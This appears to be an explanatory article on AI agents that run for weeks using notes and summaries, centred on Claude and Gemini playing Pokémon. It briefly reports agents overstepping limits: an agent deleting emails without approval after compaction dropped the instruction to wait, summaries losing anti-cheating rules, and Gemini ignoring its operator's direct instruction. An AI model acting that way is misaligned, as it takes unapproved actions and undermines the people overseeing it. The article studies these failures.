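# AI agents that run for weeks on their own notes: game playthroughs and multi-agent villages

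## How a language model keeps working for weeks

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in most recent models images too, and produces text. On its own, it answers once and stops. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model reads its situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Many agents finish within minutes or hours, but since 2025 several public projects have run agents for weeks. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have played through Pokémon games, and Claude has run a small shop. In the AI Village, which a charity operates in public, a group of models has worked on open-ended tasks every weekday since April 2025. All these agents keep what they learn mainly in notes. Notes here means any text an agent writes for its own later use, whether the project calls it memory, a notepad or a knowledge base.

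### Why the agent needs notes

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, hold what it learned in training, and they do not normally change while an agent runs. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe today's agents as fixed-weight models with editable text memory. There are exceptions, such as the open model that Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained during a Pokémon game in *Continual Harness*. Usually, though, the model is the same after three weeks of play as on the first day, and anything it has found out since must reach it as text.

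A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at each step. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) had an agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each and write a comparison. After five steps, the context held 335,000 tokens, 96% of them file contents. The newer Claude models of March 2026 could hold a million tokens, but earlier ones were limited to 200,000 and would have failed partway through. Models also recall what is in the window less accurately as it fills, a problem called "context rot". An agent that plays for weeks takes many thousands of steps, so it would eventually fill a larger window too.

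The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the prompt, the tools, any maps and the notes, and it controls when old text is cleared. Binksmith describes a typical cycle in *How the AI Village works*. The harness assembles a prompt from a description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's notes, and recent events. The model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends it in a new prompt. This repeats until the history grows too long and the harness clears it.

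Before its history is cleared, the agent usually gets a chance to write down what it should keep. This step is called consolidation, a term researchers borrowed from the study of human memory. Some use it more broadly. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, uses it for any reworking of short-term traces into general long-term knowledge. Once the history is gone, the agent can learn about an event missing from its notes only if the event left some trace in the world.

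### Summaries, running notes and files

By default, most coding agents replace their history with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Near the context limit, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old text and starts again from the summary. In Isabella He's test, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all eight documents. Of the six facts tested, it contained the three main ones but none of the three fine details from the appendix tables.

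This is often good enough to get a task done. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made leading models summarise earlier or later during long programming and research tasks. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of two models with million-token windows, though an older model with a smaller window did worse on one set of tasks when it had to summarise more often. Summaries were less reliable at preserving the conditions attached to a task. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

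An agent may then break a condition while appearing to carry on as before. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to take no action until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

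With running notes, the agent instead appends an entry at each consolidation and leaves the older entries as they are until the notes take up too much room and it has to shorten them. The AI Village does this, with its own rules on when and how much to cut. The agent loses less at each clearing, but shortening the notes can damage them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses the term "context collapse" for cases where a model rewrites all its accumulated notes and abruptly reduces them to something much shorter and less informative.

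The damage can also build up slowly. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, with those lessons in its context, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it drew its lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every one. The material was the same, which suggests that the piecemeal rewriting caused the decline. These were general lessons about types of puzzle, and a plain record such as "the shop is north of the river" may well hold up better under rewriting.

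The remaining approach keeps most notes in files outside the context window. The agent creates, edits and opens them with a tool, and only what it opens takes up space in the window. In a programming system built by Anthropic, one agent split a product description into a list of tasks, and another built the features one at a time and left files for the next session. According to a talk page from AI Engineer, a developers' conference, it left a feature list, a progress file, a code repository and a flag for each feature showing whether it passed its tests. Files can hold far more than a summary, but the agent has to open the right one. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each summary and told the model where to find it, scores did not improve, and one older model did worse. Many systems combine the approaches. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming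 agent, uses both summaries and stored memory.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent in an adventure game has the goal of reaching the harbour. It spends forty actions walking through a manor house, opening cupboards and talking to a gardener. It also pushes once at a gate, which does not move. At consolidation it reduces the forty actions to four lines:

- Searched the hall and the kitchen; took a lamp.
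- The gardener says the harbour is past the east gate.
- East gate did not open on one push; probably locked.
- Cellar not searched yet.

Some days later the notes have grown too long, and the agent shortens these lines to two:

- The harbour is past the east gate, which is locked.
- Have a lamp; need a key.

The gate was only stuck, and a second push would have opened it, but nothing in the notes would now lead the agent to try one. The notes no longer include the word "probably" or record that the guess was based on a single push. The agent inferred from the guess that it needed a key, and finding one is now listed as a task, while the unsearched cellar is no longer mentioned. The agent may spend hours looking for a key that does not exist, because it will find a reason to continue each time it reads its notes.

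"Locked" is a false entry, meaning a statement in the notes that was untrue when the agent wrote it or has since become untrue. When such an entry in an agent's goals or summaries keeps misdirecting its actions, Google DeepMind calls this "context poisoning" in its account of Gemini playing Pokémon.

Real systems also lose the "probably". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for agents. Both turned hedged remarks into flat assertions, which agents acted on even though they usually discounted the hedged versions. The products registered corrections made in the same conversation, but when facts changed outside it, the old statement stayed in the store with nothing to mark it as outdated. Kwon built a small number of test cases by hand, so they are stronger evidence that this happens than of how often it does.

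### History: Generative Agents and Voyager (2023)

Two projects from the spring of 2023 tried out much of this early, with models that are now long out of date. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 characters in a simulated town for two game days. Each had a "memory stream", a full log in plain English. The software chose which entries to show the model by adding three scores: how recently the character had last used the entry, how important the model had rated it, and how closely it matched the present situation. Two or three times a day the model also wrote "reflections", general conclusions from the log, and it planned each day in advance. Without a plan, a character named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The researchers gave one character the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited twelve others and five came; four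 more said they were interested but never planned to attend. The course text *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches this design. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft, a game of exploring and building with no fixed ending. When an action succeeded, the agent stored it as a short program in a searchable "skill library". Without the library, progress tended to level off in the later stages. The model also proposed its own next tasks, under an overall goal from the researchers to discover as many diverse things as possible.

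### Continuity of purpose: five signs

People distinguish agents from tools partly by their persistence. An agent is expected to resume its aim after an interruption, and to try another way when one fails, without somebody directing each step. A translation program stops once it has returned its text, and any further purpose has to come from its next user. But persistence alone is weak evidence of agency. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees for years, but the purpose is still that of whoever set the dial. When Park and colleagues write of characters doing things and going places, they call it shorthand and claim no genuine agency.

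It is more practical to ask what an observer could find in the record of a run. Continuity of purpose means pursuing the same aim across cleared contexts, so that later work builds on earlier work. Five observable signs count towards it:

- The agent resumes its aim after the harness clears its context.
- Its work accumulates, so that today's efforts start from yesterday's results.
- It corrects its notes when the world contradicts them.
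- It keeps the aim when nobody restates it.
- It drops the aim when told to.

An agent might return to its aim each time its context is cleared but repeat the same failed attempt, so it makes no progress. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of correction. An agent notes a sheep on a hillside, later enlarges the original image, finds that the animal was a wolf, and changes both the note and its plan. It could correct the note because the system keeps an unaltered record alongside the notes. In the invented manor house, no such record survived, so the agent could have discovered its mistake only by pushing the gate again.

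It is hard to observe whether an agent can keep an aim that nobody restates, because most long projects include constant reminders of it. Whether the agent stops when people call off the task helps to show if the aim was guiding its actions at all, since an agent that carries on may only be following a stale note or a habit. An agent can also lose its aim without being asked to drop it, through drift, a gradual movement of its actions or beliefs away from the assigned goal or from the facts.

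### Where continuity can come from

The most obvious source is the standing goal, which people write into the prompt and the agent sees again at every step. Binksmith explains that the AI Village's organisers put a reminder of the current goal in each agent's system prompt. An agent that returns to its task after its context is cleared may just be reading its instructions. Repeating an instruction has a measurable effect. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction about emails after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions in 100 to 13.

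An agent's notes can also determine whether a project continues. Binksmith reports that an agent in the Village sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never posts again. Notes can help a different agent too. *Voyager* reports a test in which AutoGPT, another agent program, received Voyager's library in a new Minecraft world. The text of the library was all that carried over from the earlier play. AutoGPT had failed at all four test tasks without the library, but completed three of them at least once in three tries when it had it.

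The saved state of the world also helps an agent continue its work. A game save puts the player back in the same town with the same possessions, and a code repository still contains last week's work. Karten and colleagues reloaded the saved game between rounds of training, so the position in the game advanced even as the model's weights changed. In the Village, agents sometimes rediscover things from their projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that their notes no longer contain.

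Finally, training gives a model dispositions, which are tendencies it brings to every run, whatever is in the prompt or notes. They do not always favour the assigned aim. In *Generative Agents*, the party's host rarely refused a suggestion, even when it did not suit her character, and over time the interests of others reshaped her own. The researchers suspected that this came from the training that makes models polite and cooperative. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the company added context resets to its harness. Of the four sources, dispositions come closest to a purpose of the agent's own, and they are the hardest to isolate. An observer would need to see the same aim return in a run where nobody restates it, it is absent from the notes and the saved world shows no trace of it.

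## Claude plays Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player travels through a fictional region, catches and trains creatures, and defeats eight gym leaders to win their badges. A player with all eight badges crosses a cave called Victory Road and fights a final series of opponents. The story moves forward only when the player finds certain items or talks to certain characters, some of them easy to miss. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, began having Claude play the game in June 2024. Claude finished it in May 2026, after about ten models and several restarts.

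### From a side project to a public stream

Hershey helped Anthropic's customers build agents and wanted somewhere to practise building them himself. In the MLOps Community interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he recalls that a colleague had already connected Claude to the game, and that he took up the idea because it sounded like the most fun. He tested each new model as it came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, got out of the player's house and wandered about. An updated version that October got as far as its first Pokémon. Hershey posted clips for his colleagues and considered a public stream, but decided it would be over in about twelve hours.

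He also had a research reason. Most tests of language models at the time consisted of one question and one graded answer, while a badge gave a clear measure of progress after ten hours of work. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he says he could have programmed a route through the game, but this would only have tested whether Claude followed instructions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to get far in the game. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025) reported that the model had won three badges, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet had never left the house where the game begins. A public Twitch stream of the playthrough started the same month.

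The three badges took roughly 35,000 actions. In each action, Claude writes out its reasoning, often in several paragraphs, and then sends input to the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an essay from the stream's first weeks, estimates that this took perhaps 140 hours and notes that an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. Readers objected that the human figure favours experienced players and ignores those who give up, but even a generous correction would leave Claude far slower.

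### The harness

At launch, Claude had three tools. One pressed the console's buttons. Another, the navigator, walked the character to any reachable spot Claude picked on the current screen. Hershey added it because Claude was poor at judging where it stood in relation to its target. The third let Claude edit its notes, which Hershey called the knowledge base, and Claude decided what to add, change or delete. The harness included these notes in every prompt. After each action, it also sent Claude a screenshot and data read directly from the game's memory, such as the character's location, badges and money.

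Every 30 actions, Claude summarised what it had just done, and the summary replaced the detailed history. Hershey told MLOps Community that summaries would grow too long if they had to include everything, so the knowledge base held information needed for longer. Claude took 16,884 actions in about three days on the stream, which implies some 560 summaries. To retain a fact for that long without recording it in the knowledge base, Claude would have had to carry it through hundreds of summaries.

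After each summary, a second copy of Claude, called "critic Claude", checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and passed its comments to the Claude that was playing. A critic can spot entries that contradict each other more easily than a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the notes. In Cerulean City, for example, the notes placed the character at the door of the Pokémon Center, where a player heals the team, when it was in front of an ordinary house. Claude discovered the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened.

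Claude got its standing goal from a short prompt, which said that it was playing Pokémon, and the saved game preserved its badges, items and position. Claude needed its notes to keep track of the rest, such as which corridors it had tried and where to go next. Hershey kept changing the harness as new models arrived, mostly by deleting instructions he had written to prevent an older model's mistakes.

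### 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon

The first public run was mainly a trial. In the second, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels that comes between the first two badges. It went back to opponents it had already beaten, moved slowly along solid walls looking for exits, and kept choosing a dead end because it looked closer than the real route. Claude eventually got out and won a second badge, but it never worked out that it then had to talk to a character called Bill to advance the story. It kept going round the same buildings and wrote that the game might be broken. The run ended at 35,000 actions with two badges, while Anthropic's published run had won three in about the same number. Results evidently varied, and the chart shows what 3.7 Sonnet could do on a good run.

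For the third run, Hershey replaced the knowledge base with short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit and archive. A regular viewer quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* thought the change improved Claude's navigation, but it also let Claude delete notes it still needed. After about 25 hours in Mt. Moon, Claude's whole team fainted, and the game moved the character back to a Pokémon Center outside the cave. Engadget reports that Claude lost on purpose to escape, and counts this among its more inventive solutions. Claude then wrongly concluded from the new location that it had got through Mt. Moon, and deleted all its notes on the route.

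Those notes were the main result of 25 hours in the cave. Claude misread where the character stood, drew a false conclusion from that single mistake, and the harness let it delete the notes immediately and permanently. If the old files had been archived instead, Claude could have recovered them when it encountered the cave again.

### Opus 4 and its guide

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at keeping "memory files", and illustrated this with a "Navigation Guide" it had written while playing Pokémon. The guide advised trying the opposite approach when stuck, and changing the vertical coordinate when sideways movement failed. These are general rules that would apply equally well to any maze, the type of lesson that Zhang and colleagues saw decay under repeated rewriting. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic also said that Opus 4 had played for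 24 hours, against 45 minutes for its predecessor. The 45-minute figure cannot refer to how long the software kept running, since 3.7 Sonnet had already been on the stream for weeks.

On the public stream, Opus 4 won the same three badges as 3.7 Sonnet's best run. Its memory was simpler than the announcement suggested. Hershey gave it one file, created by the harness, and said this worked much better than letting 3.7 Sonnet create as many files as it liked. Opus 4 also kept closer count of its failures. After a hundred steps on one problem, its text expressed frustration, and Hershey had to do more in the prompt to reassure it that nothing was wrong.

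Over the following months, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story either, although they reached the sticking points sooner. They got stuck in an underground hideout with floor tiles that spin the character across the room, and in the gym of the fourth leader, Erika.

### Opus 4.5: four days around a gym

Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got past both, but Erika's gym alone took it about four days and 8,000 steps. A small tree blocks the way to the gym, and the player has to remove it with a move called Cut. Claude walked in circles around the top of the building, looking for a way through, and tried to pass through solid walls. It correctly noted in its written reasoning that Cut had something to do with getting in, so it tried to cut through the gym's roof.

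The tree was visible on the screen as Claude walked by, but Claude did not recognise it and so could not record its position. Its notes could preserve the clue and list the walls it had already tried, but after rereading them Claude could only return to the same building with the same half of the answer. The reminder may even have done harm, since viewers noticed that Opus 4.5 overlooked and misidentified more when it was close to its target. In the hideout, after searching for an elevator for hours, it mistook a grey wall for one.

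Claude eventually gave up on the gym and went to the hideout, which the game allows a player to do first. The hideout took most of the next 13,000 steps. When Claude came back, it found the right tree almost immediately. None of the viewers who described this attributed it to a new note. Returning without a long string of failed searches in its context may have helped, but nobody tested this.

A note can also cause a loop. In 2026 Qingze Hu, a hobbyist, built a Pokémon harness that shows the model its notes at every turn, and described the results in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. In an early run, a small model on Hu's own computer, not Claude, wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and reread this before every move. It could have checked the note against each screenshot, but it relied on the note for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the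 run. Hu then told the model in the prompt that its notes were its own past guesses, and that it had to take a concrete action to retest any claim that it was stuck.

### Opus 4.5: eight badges and a blocked cave

Opus 4.5 next got stuck in Silph Co., an office building with many floors. To move on, it had to pick up a key card from the ground in an out-of-the-way room. Claude treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them, even though the harness put a small label on them. It rechecked the floors for weeks. It rarely noticed the card, and when it did, it usually dismissed it as an irrelevant character. Then, on one visit, it picked the card up for no reason that viewers could identify. Silph Co. had taken just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game before it.

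A mansion on Cinnabar Island took another 112,000 steps. Switches there open some barriers and close others, and Claude could not work out which did what. It kept drawing wrong conclusions and recording them in its notes. It eventually found the key it needed, apparently by luck, and went on to win all eight badges. At about 230,000 steps it was stuck on the puzzles in Victory Road, and Hershey soon restarted the game with the next model.

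Viewers compared Claude Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on constant note-taking. Much of the time, Claude could refer to roughly the last fifteen minutes of play and depended on its notes for anything older. With a good note it could repeat a journey about as well as a person, but one mistaken assumption could set it back for days. A person would probably have stopped after searching the same floors for weeks, but several of Claude's breakthroughs came only because it kept trying long after viewers had declared the run hopeless.

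### Opus 4.6 and 4.7: reaching the end

Opus 4.6 began again in early 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Its notes looked very different from those of the first models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares it with 3.5 Sonnet after 14,000 steps each. The older model had 31 files, was still in the second town and had recorded what characters told it, whether or not it was useful. Two of its files were near-duplicates about the same subject, and one contained the line:

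- "Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillar Pokémon."

Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories, one of them a list of lessons from its own failures. Two of its entries were:

- "Gen 1 Bag Limit: 20 items max. Toss unneeded TMs before dungeons."
- "B1F y=16 wall CONFIRMED SOLID at ALL x=9-28 (step 14557)"

The first is a warning that the player can carry only 20 items and should throw out spare TMs, which teach moves, before entering a maze. The second describes a wall on a basement floor, including the exact stretch Claude tested and when, so a later reader could see how much evidence there was. The invented note about the locked gate had lost this information. However, Anthropic chose these examples and does not state whether the two models played with the same harness.

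Opus 4.6 was stuck for months in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. It often noticed that one tile looked different but mistook it for an item or a decoration. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the entry while tidying its notes. It also had a move called Dig, which takes the player out of a cave and resets the boulders, so a confused decision to leave could undo days of work.

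For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. The model could also press more buttons in a single step. By then he had removed other help, including the critic Claude, some hints about the graphics and much of the general advice in the prompt. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without enlarging anything. It wrote down solutions to the boulder puzzles and used them to solve the same puzzles several times. It was also lucky that none of its Pokémon could learn Dig and that it had thrown away the item that teaches the move.

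Even then, the notes were not enough on their own. In one puzzle, both the notes and the stored screenshots showed a switch to the left, yet Claude took nearly a day to settle on pushing the boulder that way. In May 2026 it reached the final opponents. It lost narrowly to the last one, bought healing items, tried again, and won. Gemini and GPT models had finished Pokémon games the year before, with harnesses that gave them more help.

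### Did Claude's notes get better?

Viewers who say that Opus 4.5 and its successors keep better notes mostly mean that these models make more use of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote many notes but seldom read them. Opus 4.5 read its notes regularly and could usually return to a place once it had written down how to get there.

The best example of Claude using its notes to resume an old goal spans more than 100,000 steps. In a park called the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 found one essential item but left another, a set of gold teeth, nearby. A character gives the player Strength, the move that shifts boulders, in exchange for the teeth. Claude had mentioned Strength earlier, so leaving the teeth behind was bad planning. By the time it needed Strength for Victory Road, the goal of finding the teeth had disappeared from its recent history many times, but it followed its stored notes back and retrieved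 the teeth quickly.

But much else changed along with the notes. Opus 4.5 could recognise doors, shops and the main characters, which earlier models often could not. A model that cannot recognise a Pokémon Center cannot use directions that mention one, so better vision alone would have made old notes more useful. Hershey also made the hideout easier for Opus 4.5 by marking the spinning tiles as obstacles and taking the screenshot only after the character had stopped. Step counts are also hard to compare, because Opus 4.7 could do more in each step. *Research Notes*, an account of running 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic harness, stresses how strongly results in this game depend on the tools around the model. Nobody has published full runs of the old models on the newest harness, mostly because they cost too much.

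Other tasks allow cleaner comparisons between models. Anthropic tested several models on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, using the same setup and letting each model summarise its own context. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much room it had for summarising, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Stronger models also search better, so the summaries may explain only part of the gap. A later test on the card game Slay the Spire addressed this problem by measuring each model with and without files. Anthropic reported that stored notes helped Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, three times as much as they helped Opus 4.8.

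The improvement in note-taking therefore looks real, and it probably explains a good part of how quickly Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road. It does not explain why Opus 4.7 finished the game. Opus 4.6 took careful notes and still spent months in the last cave because it did not recognise a switch.

### Fable 5 plays from screenshots alone

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 included a stronger result on Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models had struggled with this game even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 beat it with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic released a time-lapse video of the full run, with a caption stating that the model received raw screenshots and had no maps, navigation aids or additional game-state information. Anthropic did not publish the code, the cost, or the number of actions or attempts, and did not describe what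 notes the model kept.

Hu tried to check the claim but had to guess at missing details, including that Anthropic's harness kept some form of summary or notes. Hu's harness is about 800 lines of code. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its notes, and could either press buttons or overwrite the notes completely. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the recent history. The game kept running while the model was thinking. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because that was the copy Hu had.

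In July 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, when the model was heading to Mt. Moon. This single run supports Anthropic's claim only for the opening of the game, and anything beyond that is extrapolation. Hu estimates that a full playthrough would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars.

The notes worked as intended. Hu supplied a blank page, which the model divided into sections for its team, items, milestones and critical facts. Early on, it bumped into a ledge, looked for a gap and wrote "ledges only crossable downward". The entry remained through dozens of summaries, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again. When its strongest Pokémon ran low on moves, it changed the plan in its notes to avoiding all battles until it reached the next Pokémon Center.

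Then Hu read the reasoning and found that some of the notes described things that had not happened yet. At turn 78, the model wrote that it should go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. The prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it had evidently absorbed guides to this well-documented game. Hershey had presented the original project as a model exploring a game it had never been trained to play. The Claude models may not have been trained to play Red, but they also drew on remembered facts about it, such as the order of the gym leaders and, in later versions, the rough location of cave exits. A list of next steps in an agent's notes can look like a plan based on experience when most of it came from training.

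### The same notes in an unfamiliar game

Hu tried the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, a game set largely in a different region. Fable 5 never got across Route 29, near the start. It began the game three times in 763 turns, each time losing its position but keeping its notes, which included the correct rule about ledges and a list of the gaps it had already tried. The model knew which town it was heading for, but its memory of the region was much vaguer than for FireRed, and Hu attributes the failure to this vagueness. The route may also have been harder for the model to read, and one attempt is not enough to separate the two explanations.

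For a further test, Hu looked for a game that the model could hardly have read about, and chose a fan-made one, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, from January 2026. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) compares 2,000 turns of it with the 2,000 turns of FireRed:

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, as hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | about 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
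| Output tokens per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable 5 updated its notes almost equally often in both games but made only about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar one. Hu attributes this to the lack of guides for the unfamiliar game, but acknowledges that it also opens with a much harder maze. Hu plans a fairer test that would keep FireRed's graphics and rules but rearrange its map.

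The notes were still useful. After losing to another recruit, the model wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It kept lists of dead ends and of characters it had talked to. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark, and it invented a notation for maps, with entries such as "Right ^^ pads go N, center vv pads return S".

The model had more trouble recording places so that it could find them again. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center, but walked on because it was searching for a warehouse. At turn 1,570, it received an errand and correctly noted "CHEF at Island 5 PokeCenter", then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, at turn 1,968, its notes listed an unexplored staircase with a guess in brackets: "to town/PokeCenter?"

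## Gemini plays Pokémon

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started a public stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025, about a month after Claude's stream began. Gemini finished Blue in five weeks, a year before Claude finished Red, which is almost the same game. By the end of 2025, Gemini models had finished two more Pokémon games. But Zhang gave Gemini more help than Claude had, and he kept adding to it during the first game. People have argued ever since about how much of Gemini's success was due to the model itself.

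### The harness for Pokémon Blue

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the finished harness in an appendix. The system prompt stated that Gemini was playing Pokémon Blue and that its goal was to beat the game, and included an instruction to explore and a few general tips. Each turn, the harness sent Gemini a screenshot and a text description of the game's state, read from the console's memory, and Gemini replied with button presses.

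After every 100 turns, a summary replaced the detailed history. The summaries accumulated in the context, and every 1,000 turns the agent compressed them again. Gemini's first run took more than 100,000 actions, so at this rate it would have written about a thousand summaries and compressed them about a hundred times. By the end, anything it knew about the first towns had been condensed many times.

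Gemini also kept three ranked goals (primary, secondary and tertiary), along with lists for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and team composition. The primary goal might be to win a badge, and the secondary goal to fetch an item needed to reach it. Gemini could change its goals at any time.

Every 25 turns, another copy of the model, Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the recent play and tried to point out false statements. It also gave a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. According to Zhang's page about the project, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), these suggestions came from what the model had learned about the game in training and could often be wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered supplying a proper walkthrough but decided this would be unfair.

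Gemini had no notepad in Blue, so the only text it wrote for its own later use was its summaries and goals. In June 2025, Zhang still listed letting Gemini write down important information as a future idea. The harness kept the map, recording the position, ground type and number of visits for each tile the character explored, and gave it to Gemini as text. Gemini could not enter anything false in this map, nor could it discard the map as Claude had discarded its notes on Mt. Moon.

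Gemini relied on this text because it could hardly read the Game Boy screen. During one part of the game, Zhang removed the images, and Gemini played about as well without them. Gemini could also call on two helpers, both copies of the model with special prompts. One planned routes of up to 150 actions by working through a search procedure in its reasoning and checking the result against the map. The other solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road.

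### Two completions of Blue

Gemini became champion on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. Zhang kept building the harness during the run. He added the route planner in mid-April, when Gemini could not get through a maze of spinning tiles in the Rocket Hideout, the underground base where several Claude models also got stuck. He added the boulder helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and was making slow progress on the others. The prompt also grew more detailed, with tips such as using the move Surf when a long route crossed water.

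Zhang maintains that he only improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave no specific hints, with one exception. He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key, because he considered that requirement a bug in the game. Viewers also remember him instructing Gemini, while it was lost in the hideout, to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor. It seems to have put its existing plan ahead of his direct instruction.

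The second run was meant to test whether Gemini could finish the game without help. It began on 22 May with a fixed harness and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang promised not to intervene unless a fault in the system made progress impossible, in which case he would fix it and restart the game. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run, even though it also went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult cave that players can skip. The prompt, the tools and the model had all changed since the first run began, so nobody can tell which change saved the most time. But the run showed that the harness and the model could finish the game without further repairs.

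Both runs required Gemini to pursue goals over long periods. To get the move Flash, which lights up dark caves, it had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, go back to find the man who gives out the move, catch a Pokémon that could learn it, make room in the team and teach it. In a separate run, Gemini lost to Misty, the second gym leader, then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout for the rematch, which it won. The prompt contained only the goal of beating the game, so Gemini had to come up with the training itself and continue it through many summaries. However, it could see its own list of goals throughout, and may have needed to do little more than follow it.

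Gemini 2.5 Pro could hold a million tokens in its context, so Zhang could have cleared its history much less often. Google reports that this would probably have made the agent play worse. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The observation is anecdotal, but it suggests that keeping too much history in context can hurt an agent's performance, just as keeping too little can.

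### Context poisoning: the search for the Tea

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In the 2004 remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants a special item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini had evidently absorbed descriptions of both versions in training and mixed them up, and it set out to find the Tea several times.

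*Gemini 2.5* does not record where the Tea was first mentioned. Gemini may have written it directly into its goals, or Guidance Gemini, which had the same training, may have put it into a walkthrough. Google attributes such fixations to both goal-setting and Guidance Gemini.

The harness's design makes it fairly clear why such a mistake could last. Suppose "find the Tea" becomes the primary goal. Gemini spends the next 100 turns looking for it, so the summary of those turns describes a search for the Tea. The harness then clears the detailed history, leaving a goal and a summary that agree with each other. Guidance Gemini reads both and can easily criticise how Gemini is searching without asking whether the item exists. After 1,000 turns, Gemini compresses ten summaries that all mention the Tea. The item's existence now seems well supported, although every mention goes back to the same mistake.

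The game did little to correct Gemini's belief that the guard was waiting for Tea. If an agent's notes put a door in the wrong place, the agent finds out when it walks there. But when Gemini searched a building and found no Tea, the Tea could still be in the next one. The guard's refusal to let Gemini pass also fitted the belief. If Gemini began to doubt the goal of finding Tea and removed it, the summaries could lead it to add the goal again.

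Gemini spent "many, many hours" on the Tea, according to Google, which gives no total. Google counts this as a fixation. It calls the worst cases "context poisoning", in which false information about the game fills many parts of the context and can take very long to undo. In these cases, Gemini followed plans that made no sense to anyone watching. It entered and left a house, hoping this would make a guard move. It also let its whole team faint so that the game would move it out of a cave, as Claude had done in Mt. Moon.

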